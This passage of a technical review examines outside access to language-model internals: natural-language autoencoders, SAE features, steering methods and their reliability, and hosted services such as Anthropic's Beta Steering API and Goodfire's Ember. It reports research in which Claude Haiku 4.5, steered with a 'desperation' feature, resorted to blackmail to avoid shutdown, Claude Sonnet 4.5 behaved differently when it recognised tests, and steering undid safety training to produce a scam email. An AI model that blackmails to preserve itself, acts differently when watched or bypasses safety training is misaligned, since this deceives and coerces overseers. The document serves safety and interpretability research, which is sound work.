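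The NLA still failed in most attempts, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. It also had an advantage over the SAE, because its two parts began as copies of the model under study, which had learned from the Oxford documents. The advantage is fair, since a developer auditing a real model could build an NLA the same way, but doing so requires access to the weights.

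#### Why NLAs are available only for open-weight models

Anthropic released its code for training NLAs, along with finished NLAs for several open-weight models, which people can try on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. It did not release the NLAs for Claude. An NLA contains a lightly retrained copy of the model it describes, so publishing one for Claude would come close to publishing Claude's weights. An NLA for a closed model therefore has to stay on the developer's machines, unlike a feature dictionary.

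Hosting an NLA would be expensive because it generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. A 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million tokens of descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Training is also expensive. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs. But an NLA seems to keep working on later versions of the same model, so a developer may not have to train a new one for each update.

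A hosted NLA could let researchers choose the text and tokens and get descriptions back. Some developers might object that the descriptions would reveal reasoning their APIs hide. Outsiders currently can't even repeat all of the experiments on Claude's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one, because the system prompt rewarded even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, apparently because it depends on the exact sampling settings.

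### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the teams best placed to build feature dictionaries have moved on to other work. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on problems that matter directly for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and more complex ones only when these fail.

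Their main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better than complex methods here.

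One reader of the announcement objected that major discoveries rarely come from people who plan for impact within ten years. If that is right, the work that teams are now dropping could prove the most valuable. But a developer's staff choose what to build based on their current priorities, and a labelled dictionary for outsiders is hard to justify if the staff no longer rely on one themselves.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how they interact. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming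 less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

Neither team has abandoned SAEs. Anthropic used features to check a hypothesis from an NLA about Opus 4.6, and in June 2026 it published work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. But each new model needs its own dictionary, with new labels, and outsiders can't count on getting one. The change could make activations easier to supply, because a developer that monitors its models' activations during use must already have software to capture them.

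Dictionaries may also be less necessary than researchers thought. They became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly a mistake caused by poor tools and flawed early models. In preliminary checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team at Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how one defines a single function and how much weak activity one counts.

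In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. On open-weight models, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar passages. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

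A developer could serve neuron activations without training an SAE, though it would still have to label the neurons. The replies needn't be very large. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. However, neurons are inside the MLP, so a researcher who received both their activations and the layer's inputs could begin to work out the weights. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether these findings apply to closed models with unpublished designs. In November, Neuronpedia (2026) added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, which should help outsiders test the idea on other models first.

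## How steering controls work and how reliable they are

A feature's label describes only what activates it, so a researcher who wants to know how the feature affects the output has to change its strength while the model runs. An interface for this can simply let the researcher name a feature or upload a direction, set a strength and get text back.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest form of steering adds a direction d to the activation h, multiplied by a strength a:

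h → h + a d

The direction can come from a feature dictionary, from the difference between the average activations of two groups, or from training.

Clamping, which Anthropic used for its Golden Gate Claude demonstration, fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value c. If the feature's current strength is f, the software makes up the difference:

h → h + (c − f) d

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes steering a feature in four steps. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the model's activation h, the software replaces the feature's value f with a chosen value c, the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the software adds back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to capture. Without the last step, the model would continue from an imperfect copy of its activation, and the researcher couldn't separate the resulting damage from the effect of the feature.

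In the toy SAE from the first section, h is (3, 1, −0.5), the "rhyme" feature has the direction (0, 1, 0) and its strength is 0.5. The table shows what steering "rhyme" does to the activation and to another feature, "legal text", when the SAE reads the result:

| Operation on "rhyme" | New activation | "Legal text" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, −0.5) | 0 |
| Add 1.5 | (3, 2.5, −0.5) | 0 |
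| Clamp at 0 | (3, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Clamp at 2 | (3, 2.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Clamp at 4 | (3, 4.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Clamp at 20 | (3, 20.5, −0.5) | 17 |

Adding 1.5 and clamping at 2 have the same effect on this token but not on others. If "rhyme" were already at 5 on the next token, adding 1.5 would raise it to 6.5, while clamping at 2 would lower it. Clamping at 0 turns the feature off but leaves 0.5 of its direction in the activation, because the SAE ignores weak activity.

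"Legal text" activates because its direction, (−1, 1, 0), overlaps with that of "rhyme". *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) describes the same effect in real SAEs, where pushing one feature also shifts its neighbours in proportion to how closely their directions align. In the toy case, "legal text" stays off until "rhyme" goes above 3, so a test at low strength would miss the effect.

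### Choosing the strength, layer and tokens

Steering at a strength of 20 doesn't change the 3 that represents "rabbit", but each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Steering reduces the "rabbit" part from 94% of the whole vector's length to 14%, so later layers receive much less of it.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov steered a feature for "hair" at different strengths while a Gemma 2 model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it might have without steering. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it repeated "hair" over and over. A common explanation, which *Why Steering Works* (2026) adopts as an assumption, is that strong steering moves activations outside the range seen in training, so later layers can't process them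 properly.

The right strength varies by feature. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest strength at which each of 100 features raised the refusal rate of Gemma 2 2B by 10 percentage points. Most needed a strength between 2 and 10, and 12 had not reached the threshold at 20, the highest strength tested. The researchers discarded about 24% of the results at the layer they used because they were too degraded.

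Features whose directions were close to those of other features tended to need less steering strength. A researcher could use this to decide which features to try first, but only if the developer shared the directions or published the similarities between them.

Steering strengths from different studies aren't comparable. Arad and colleagues express strength as a multiple of the activation of the prompt's most active feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features at values from 100 to 575. A steering service would have to state its unit, preferably alongside each feature's normal range.

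Studies differ on which layers are best to steer. Ronge and colleagues found that steering early layers of Llama 3.1 8B made its output chaotic, that steering late layers had little influence, and that middle layers worked best. In Gemma 2 9B, Khan and colleagues found that 3% of features failed to reach their threshold at a layer about halfway through the model, compared with 46% at a layer 86% of the way through. Arad and colleagues, however, found that the features best at promoting particular words were mostly in the last third of the model. These findings may be compatible, because steering a late layer can still change the next word but leaves few layers in which to change a broader behaviour such as refusing.

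The researcher also has to choose which tokens to steer. Steering the user's question as well as the answer may change how the model understands the question. Most methods apply the same strength at every token they steer, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. When they compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, the activations differed strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

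### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Most published measurements of steering come from small open-weight models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is one of the few quantitative tests on a closed model. The researchers chose 29 of Claude 3 Sonnet's millions of features, most of them related to social bias or politics, and steered each at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

The researchers used MMLU and PubMedQA, a test based on medical research, to check whether steering damaged the model's performance. Accuracy held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

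*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which Claude was asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it produced several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, it used "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it did not complete the sentence and produced rambling text about women in elementary teaching.

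The researchers used BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, to measure nine kinds of social bias while steering within the safe range. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A user couldn't have predicted the change in age bias from the feature's label, or known from it whether gender bias would rise or fall. Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced all nine biases, although the neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ.

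The political results were larger. Steering with a "pro-life" feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 4 points.

Steering may not cause all of this spillover. When Durmus et al. instead used prompts to tell Claude that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. The model evidently associates the two opinions, so a method that changes one is likely to change the other.

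Ronge and colleagues object that MMLU accuracy might hold up in the safe range simply because the features do very little at those strengths. This is a fair criticism of the MMLU test, but the "pro-life" feature clearly had a large effect within the range. The objection still applies to features with no measured effect on behaviour.

The study has other limits. The researchers used only multiple-choice tests and applied steering to the questions as well as the answers. They also estimated each answer's probability from just 10 samples, because getting log-probabilities from the steered model would have taken significant engineering work.

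*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, an open-weight model, towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones, and that its scores fell on tests of facts and reasoning.

### AxBench and the replies to it

Anthropic's study made only a limited comparison with other methods. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

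score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, so an answer like "hair hair hair" gets 0 even though it mentions hair.

The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows are later results from Arad and colleagues and from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

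| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features selected by Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
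| Steering vectors trained by Wu and colleagues | 0.892 | 0.624 |

Steering with SAE features scored less than a fifth as much as prompting, even though the concepts were the labels of SAE features. Arad and colleagues attribute this to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model produce something. For example, one input feature was active on the word "primary". At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

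One way to find output features is to amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely its associated words become. This takes one forward pass per feature, so a developer could test a whole dictionary and publish the results next to the labels.

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features this way improves SAE steering two to three times. The benefit from selection itself is smaller. When they reran AxBench without selecting features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, well above the original scores, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Selection raised these to 0.546 and 0.470. The higher figures also leave out concepts whose features failed the selection test, while the other methods were scored on all concepts.

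Jørgensen and Hansen attribute SAE steering's poor results to the features' labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by matching each feature's activity to the topics users had given their posts. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same one for all. On several sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score, but it remained below prompting. Features with their original labels still did badly. The method keeps only the 50 best matches from each site, so the results show that some features steer well but don't establish that a typical one does.

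Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AxBench, improved steering vectors by training them to make an answer with the target concept more likely than one without it. Prompting still did better in larger models, scoring 1.547 on Gemma 3 27B against 1.269 for the vectors. But the vectors were better at keeping a forbidden concept out when users told the model to ignore its instructions, scoring 0.734 on the same model against 0.275 for the better of two prompts. Training such vectors requires gradients through the model, so the developer of a closed model would have to offer gradients or run the training itself.

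Newer methods have sometimes beaten prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a method that varies the steering strength from token to token, as prompts do, and report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting still did better on AxBench, but that its own method was better at steering truthfulness, personality and emotion.

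However, AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and also tested knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No steering method, including a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed concepts better than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

The evidence clearly favours prompting over steering for getting a model to talk about a topic such as apple trees. But researchers studying what causes a behaviour can't use a prompt to isolate the effect of one direction, because a prompt changes many activations at once. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products, but they still recommend it for checking what features mean. For example, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction for test awareness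 brought out misaligned behaviour.

### Predicting which features will steer

Many features have similar labels, so a researcher has to decide which ones to try. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner suggested looking at which later features each one influences. They start with two features that are both active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both seem to mean "green", judging by the text on which they are most active and the words they promote. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

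The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changed the answer feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other feeds into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in software. The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

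The researchers rank a feature's connections by combining the strength of each link, calculated from the weights, with how often the two features are active together. They then tested whether this information helps Claude Opus 4.7 pick out the one feature in a group that changes the answer to a given prompt. Claude ranked the features in 10 groups, each containing three to five similar features. A score of 0 means that Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

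| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Score |
|---|---|
| Text on which each feature is most active | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words the feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Most active text, plus downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Connections helped, but a score of 0.355 still means the right feature ranked between second and third out of five on average. The test was also small, with only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

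They also tried several "desperation" features on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Only one had connections suggesting that it would make the model act on desperation rather than just discuss it. Strengthening that feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. A developer could give outsiders lists of these connections without giving them the weights.

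### What a researcher can infer from steering

If steering changes an output, then the direction used can cause that change at that layer and strength. The direction's meaning may not matter, though, because any sufficiently large push might disturb the model in the same way. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests for this with three kinds of control: vectors of the same length, vectors made from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and vectors that disturb the model's other outputs by the same amount. If the controls produce the same change, researchers shouldn't attribute it to the concept.

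A specific effect can still mislead researchers about what a feature means. Ronge and colleagues suppressed the coffee feature that is also active on "coffins" and had the model finish a sentence about a funeral. The model avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket" instead. Someone who tested the feature only on sentences about drinks would have thought the label was correct.

Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour without necessarily showing that the model uses that feature in normal operation. Raising a feature to several times its usual maximum may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Suppressing a feature that is already active is better evidence, because the change depends on something the model had computed from the prompt. The grass experiment used suppression of this kind, whereas the blackmail experiment shows what "desperation" can cause, but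 not that it normally drives Haiku's behaviour.

Steering that works on average can still fail on individual prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that one common type of steering vector pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. A researcher who wants to explain a model's behaviour in a particular conversation therefore has to test steering on that conversation.

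A lack of effect is harder to interpret. The steering strength may be too low, the layer may be wrong, or the model may represent the concept in several places and rely on the ones that weren't steered. The effect may also be too small to change the sampled text, but log-probabilities would reveal it. A null result is stronger evidence if the same intervention works on another prompt. Steering the hex-code feature changed an answer about hex codes but not the answer to the grass question, which is good evidence that the feature wasn't responsible for "Green" there.

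A researcher can run some of these checks through an interface that offers only labelled features and a strength setting. She can try other prompts and use unrelated features as rough controls. She can make a control from shuffled labels only if the service lets her upload her own vector or builds one from her examples.

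## Two hosted steering services: Anthropic's preview and Goodfire's Ember

Anthropic and Goodfire have both let outsiders steer a language model through a hosted service. Anthropic did this with Claude, a closed model, but only for a small number of testers. Goodfire opened its service, Ember, to the public and documented it in detail, but Ember ran Meta's open-weight Llama models, which people could already download and steer themselves.

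### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic published its research on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet and later that week put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that visitors to the company's chat site could talk to this version by clicking on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic had amplified one feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The blogger Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for pet pelican names, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

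Users couldn't choose another feature or change the steering strength. VentureBeat reported that in the research behind the demonstration, Anthropic had set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and that Claude then described its own physical form as the bridge. The announcement of the public version doesn't give the strength used.

Visitors could put the same question to the ordinary and the steered model and compare the answers. They couldn't find out whether a weaker setting would have left unrelated answers unchanged, or whether steering an unrelated feature at the same strength would have damaged the answers as much. Anthropic stressed that it had changed the model's activations and hadn't used a hidden prompt or fine-tuning, but visitors had to take its word for this, since a model instructed to keep mentioning the bridge might have given similar answers.

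### The Beta Steering API

Anthropic had already found that steering could undo safety training. Claude normally refuses to write scam emails, but it wrote one when Anthropic sufficiently strengthened a feature that is active when Claude reads such emails. Anthropic pointed out that its users could not do this. A steering service would give them some of this ability, which probably explains many of the conditions on Anthropic's next step, the Beta Steering API.

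Anthropic invited developers to apply through an online form. It warned that it couldn't admit everyone and asked applicants to explain who they were and how they would use the service. Successful applicants would get:

- access to steer "a subset of Claude's internal features"
- documentation and example code
- a Slack channel with Anthropic's staff and other testers, if there was enough demand

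In return, Anthropic asked testers to share what they built and comment on the design. They also had to accept these terms:

- They could not use the service in production systems or apps for customers.
- They could not use steering to cause harm or to "bypass Claude's ethical training".
- Anthropic could monitor everything they sent.
- Anthropic could revoke access at any time, for any reason.
- Anthropic would not pay them or keep their participation confidential.

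The rule against bypassing Claude's training would have been the biggest obstacle for safety researchers. On a plain reading, it ruled out repeating the scam-email experiment, the sort of result outsiders might want to check. It might also have ruled out experiments like the test-awareness steering in Anthropic's later audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic promised only steering. The form doesn't mention raw activations, the full feature dictionary, or any way for testers to upload their own directions. It also doesn't offer a way to see which features are active on a tester's text, so a tester who turned a feature off and saw no change might not have known whether it had been on. The form also omits which version of Claude the service would run, how many features it would include and how long it would last.

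In a late June 2024 talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, Anthropic's head of developer relations described a few beta testers using the API to find features for particular attributes and clamp them (Albert, 2024). He hoped to offer this to more developers later. The research he discussed was on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the preview probably used that model.

Testers probably had no log-probabilities, since researchers at Anthropic worked without them when they tested steering on Claude 3 Sonnet that October. Measuring small effects from sampled text alone takes many samples. If a feature raises the share of answers that agree with the user from 50% to 55%, a tester would need about 1,600 answers with steering and another 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

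Within these limits, a tester could still have measured how a behaviour changed with steering strength, compared features that had similar labels, or checked whether a feature had the same effect in different languages.

No tester seems to have published a project made with the API. There may have been too few testers. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had asked them to share their work. The best public evidence on how Claude's features behave under steering is therefore still Anthropic's own October 2024 study, which outsiders could not repeat. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced an end to the preview.

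### Finding and reading features with Ember

Goodfire released Ember on 23 December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Neuronpedia makes the same claim for its own API, which dates from March 2024. Goodfire had already built a chat interface for steering Llama 3 8B, which it presented in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*. Ember gave programmers similar controls over two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

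Anyone could download both models, so Ember was a test of the interface and gave no evidence about whether the developer of a closed model would allow the same access. Goodfire also didn't have to worry about users working out the weights. Ember's practical advantage was that users didn't need their own hardware. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B alone take up 140 GB at two bytes per number, more than many data-centre GPUs can hold.

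Ember had one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model. The smaller model's SAE reads layer 19 of 32 and has about 91 features active at a time, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*. The larger model's SAE reads layer 50 of 80 and has 121 active features, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*.

The best SAE depends on the task. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, report that small SAEs with few active features, placed near the middle of the model, are better for steering. They expected larger SAEs in early or late layers to work better for classification. Ember's users had to use the same SAE for both tasks.

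Goodfire's *Accessing Features* documents the calls for finding features and seeing where they are active:

| Call | What the user sent | What Ember returned |
|---|---|---|
| search | A phrase, such as "formal writing style" | Features with the most similar labels |
| neighbors | One or more features | The features closest to them |
| inspect | A conversation | The most active features |
| activations | A conversation | The strength of each available feature at each token |
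| contrast | Two sets of conversations | Features that distinguish each set from the other |
| rerank | A group of features and a phrase | The features that best match the phrase |

Search compares the user's phrase only with the features' labels, so mistakes in the labels lead to mistakes in the results. Someone who searched for "coffins" wouldn't find a feature labelled "coffee", even if it was active on both words.

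With inspect, the results depend on how the user combines a feature's activity across tokens. Suppose that in a conversation of 100 tokens, a "politeness" feature has a strength of 0.1 on 60 tokens, while a "deception" feature has a strength of 5 on one token and 0 on the rest:

| Method | "Politeness" | "Deception" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (the default) | 60 | 1 | "Politeness" |
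| Mean | 0.06 | 0.05 | "Politeness" |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | "Politeness" |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 5 | "Deception" |

A researcher looking for a single lie in a long answer would have to choose the maximum or check each token, which Ember also allowed.

Contrast does a similar job to the difference-in-means method, but it can return only features from the dictionary. In Goodfire's example, each set contains one conversation beginning "Hi how are you?", with an ordinary reply in one and a reply in pirate speech in the other. The replies differ in many ways, so the user then reranks the features by how well they match "writing style". This is convenient for an engineer who already knows what she wants, but it favours features whose labels fit the user's guess, so a researcher could easily miss an unexpected difference.

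The activations call returns a table of numbers, mostly zeros, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Users could download it and train classifiers on their own machines. In one of Goodfire's examples, a decision tree judged the sentiment of financial text from three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75% of the time. Goodfire gave no baseline, such as the score for always guessing the most common answer, so it's hard to tell how good this is. People can at least see which features led to each of the tree's decisions.

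### Editing a model with Ember

Users steered a model by creating a "variant", which is the original model plus a list of changes to features. Goodfire's documentation says values are typically between −1 and 1 but gives no unit. An older version of Goodfire's client software had a "nudge" mode, which added to a feature's strength, and a "pin" mode, which fixed it.

McGrath and colleagues demonstrated this by turning up a pirate feature in Llama 3.3 70B and asking about the Andromeda Galaxy:

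| Strength | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | The style changes completely |
| 0.6 | Most facts are right, apart from the galaxy's size |
| 1 | Many facts are wrong, and some measurements are in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong |

So the answers were already unreliable at the top of the documented range. The researchers had Claude score each answer for coherence and pirate style, and even the answer at 1.4 scored highly. They note that a judge told to check facts would presumably have caught the problem.

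Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presents this fine control as an advantage over prompting, arguing that prompts often force a binary choice, such as concise or not concise, while a feature's strength can take any value. This is somewhat exaggerated, since a prompt can ask for 50 words or 100. But a numerical setting does make it easy to plot an effect against the strength of the intervention.

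Users could also make a change conditional on another feature. In an example from Goodfire's documentation, the model talks like a pirate only when a "whales" feature is above 0.75. Users could combine conditions, and meeting a condition could also stop the model or trigger a function the user had written. A researcher could use conditions to steer only the relevant part of a conversation, which should reduce side effects elsewhere.

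Goodfire used conditional steering to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the model's features matched the pattern of a jailbreak, Ember turned up a refusal feature. Goodfire claimed that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance. Constant steering of Phi-3 Mini towards refusal had made it refuse more harmless requests. Conditional steering could avoid this problem if its detector rarely mistakes harmless prompts for jailbreaks.

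Goodfire's *Get Started* also lists example notebooks for removing knowledge from a model and for sorting data by features.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains that with Auto Steer, the user only had to describe the behaviour she wanted, and Ember would select the features and set their strengths. This saved time, but if Auto Steer changed five features at once, the result wouldn't show which of them mattered. A researcher would have to remove them one at a time to find out.

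The same guide shows users how to look at next-token logits. With these, a researcher could measure a small effect without needing thousands of samples.

Users could save a variant as a small text file and share it so that others could run the same experiment. In the older client, the file listed each feature's label, its position in the SAE, its maximum strength, and the user's setting. The maximum strength gave users some idea of what was normal for that feature.

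Users couldn't put their own vectors in the file, so they could steer only with directions from Goodfire's dictionary and couldn't run controls with shuffled labels. The feature-editing calls also had no setting for token position, which ruled out activation patching.

### Which features Goodfire removed

Goodfire filtered users' prompts and the answers they received. It also removed some features from Ember, listing three categories: harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviour.

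McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which are never active, so it's unclear how many Goodfire removed for being harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs learned from real chatbot conversations in their training data.

This filtering could hinder safety research. Someone studying how Llama recognises a request for violent material, for example, might find that the most relevant features were missing. Safety researchers could email Goodfire to request the filtered features, and Goodfire decided case by case. This resembles Shevlane's idea of deeper access for approved researchers, although Goodfire published no criteria for approval.

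The filter offered little protection against a determined user, who could download Llama and train her own SAE. McGrath and colleagues thought releasing SAEs for such models wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk from biological weapons or persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. A filter would have more effect on a closed model, because neither attackers nor researchers would have another way to reach the hidden features.

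### The open release, the end of Ember and Silico

On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Goodfire announced that it was making the SAEs public. It put them on Hugging Face and described them as the ones that powered Ember. Researchers with enough GPUs could now run the SAEs on their own copies of Llama and do what Ember didn't allow, including training probes on raw activations, steering with their own directions and computing gradients.

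In November 2025, Neuronpedia began hosting Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. Users could read feature labels, see which features were active on their own text and, from 22 November, steer the model. They could send up to four prompts at a time, each of at most 256 tokens. These limits were enough for testing a feature on short passages but not for studying an agent's long transcript.

In February 2026, about 14 months after launching Ember, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". It gave no reason in the notice, which it added to its older blog posts. That same month, Goodfire announced new funding and described its product as a "model design environment" for building and improving models. Its research has also moved away from SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying a model's neurons directly.

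Because the SAE is public, a researcher should still be able to repeat an Ember experiment after the closure if she has a variant saved from the older client. The variant records each feature's position in the SAE, so she should be able to identify the same features, although she might have to work out how Ember scaled its strength settings. An experiment on a closed model can be repeated only while the developer keeps both the model and the service running.

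Goodfire's current product is Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. Goodfire markets it to teams that train or fine-tune their own models. According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download a macOS version, and companies can run a different version on their own infrastructure.

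Silico costs companies $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. That is much less than Goodfire's custom research projects, which can easily cost over a million dollars, and the company plans lower prices and grants for safety researchers. But Silico doesn't give users access to any new models. The developer of a closed model could use it internally, while outside researchers would still be limited to open-weight models or their own.

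### What each service allowed

The table compares Anthropic's preview with Ember as Goodfire documented it. "Not promised" means that Anthropic's sign-up form doesn't mention the function.

| | Beta Steering API | Ember |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, probably Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Weights | Closed | Public |
| Features offered | An unspecified subset | One SAE per model, minus filtered and dead features |
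| Reading feature activity | Not promised | Yes, for each token |
| Reading raw activations | Not promised | No |
| Logits | Not promised | Yes, for the next token |
| Writing | Steering individual features | Steering one or more features, with optional conditions |
| Own vectors | Not promised | No |
| Who could use it | Selected applicants | The general public; safety researchers could request filtered features |
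| Main restrictions | Monitoring, no production use, no bypassing of Claude's training, access revocable at any time | Filtering of prompts, answers and features |
| Lifetime | In use by June 2024; no announced end | December 2024 to February 2026, when Goodfire announced its deprecation |

The differences matter even for a simple experiment, such as testing whether a model refuses a harmful request because of a particular "danger" feature. With Ember, a researcher could check that the feature was active on the request. She could then turn it off, measure how much the logit of the refusal's first word fell, and repeat the test with unrelated features as controls. The filter might have removed the "danger" feature, and she would then have had to ask Goodfire for it.

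With Anthropic's preview, she could have turned the feature off only if it was in the subset Anthropic offered. She would have had to judge the result from the text alone, perhaps without knowing whether the feature had been active. If the experiment had worked and Claude had complied with the request, she might also have broken the terms of service.

Neither service would have let her look for representations of danger that the SAE had missed, because that requires raw activations. With Llama, she could have downloaded the weights and done this herself, but with Claude she would have needed Anthropic to do it.

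## Fixed endpoints and programmable intervention code

A fixed-function endpoint limits researchers to operations that the provider anticipated. Ember, for instance, let users read and steer features but had no call for patching an activation. The alternative is to accept intervention code, a short program that the researcher writes and the provider runs inside the model's computation on its own machines.

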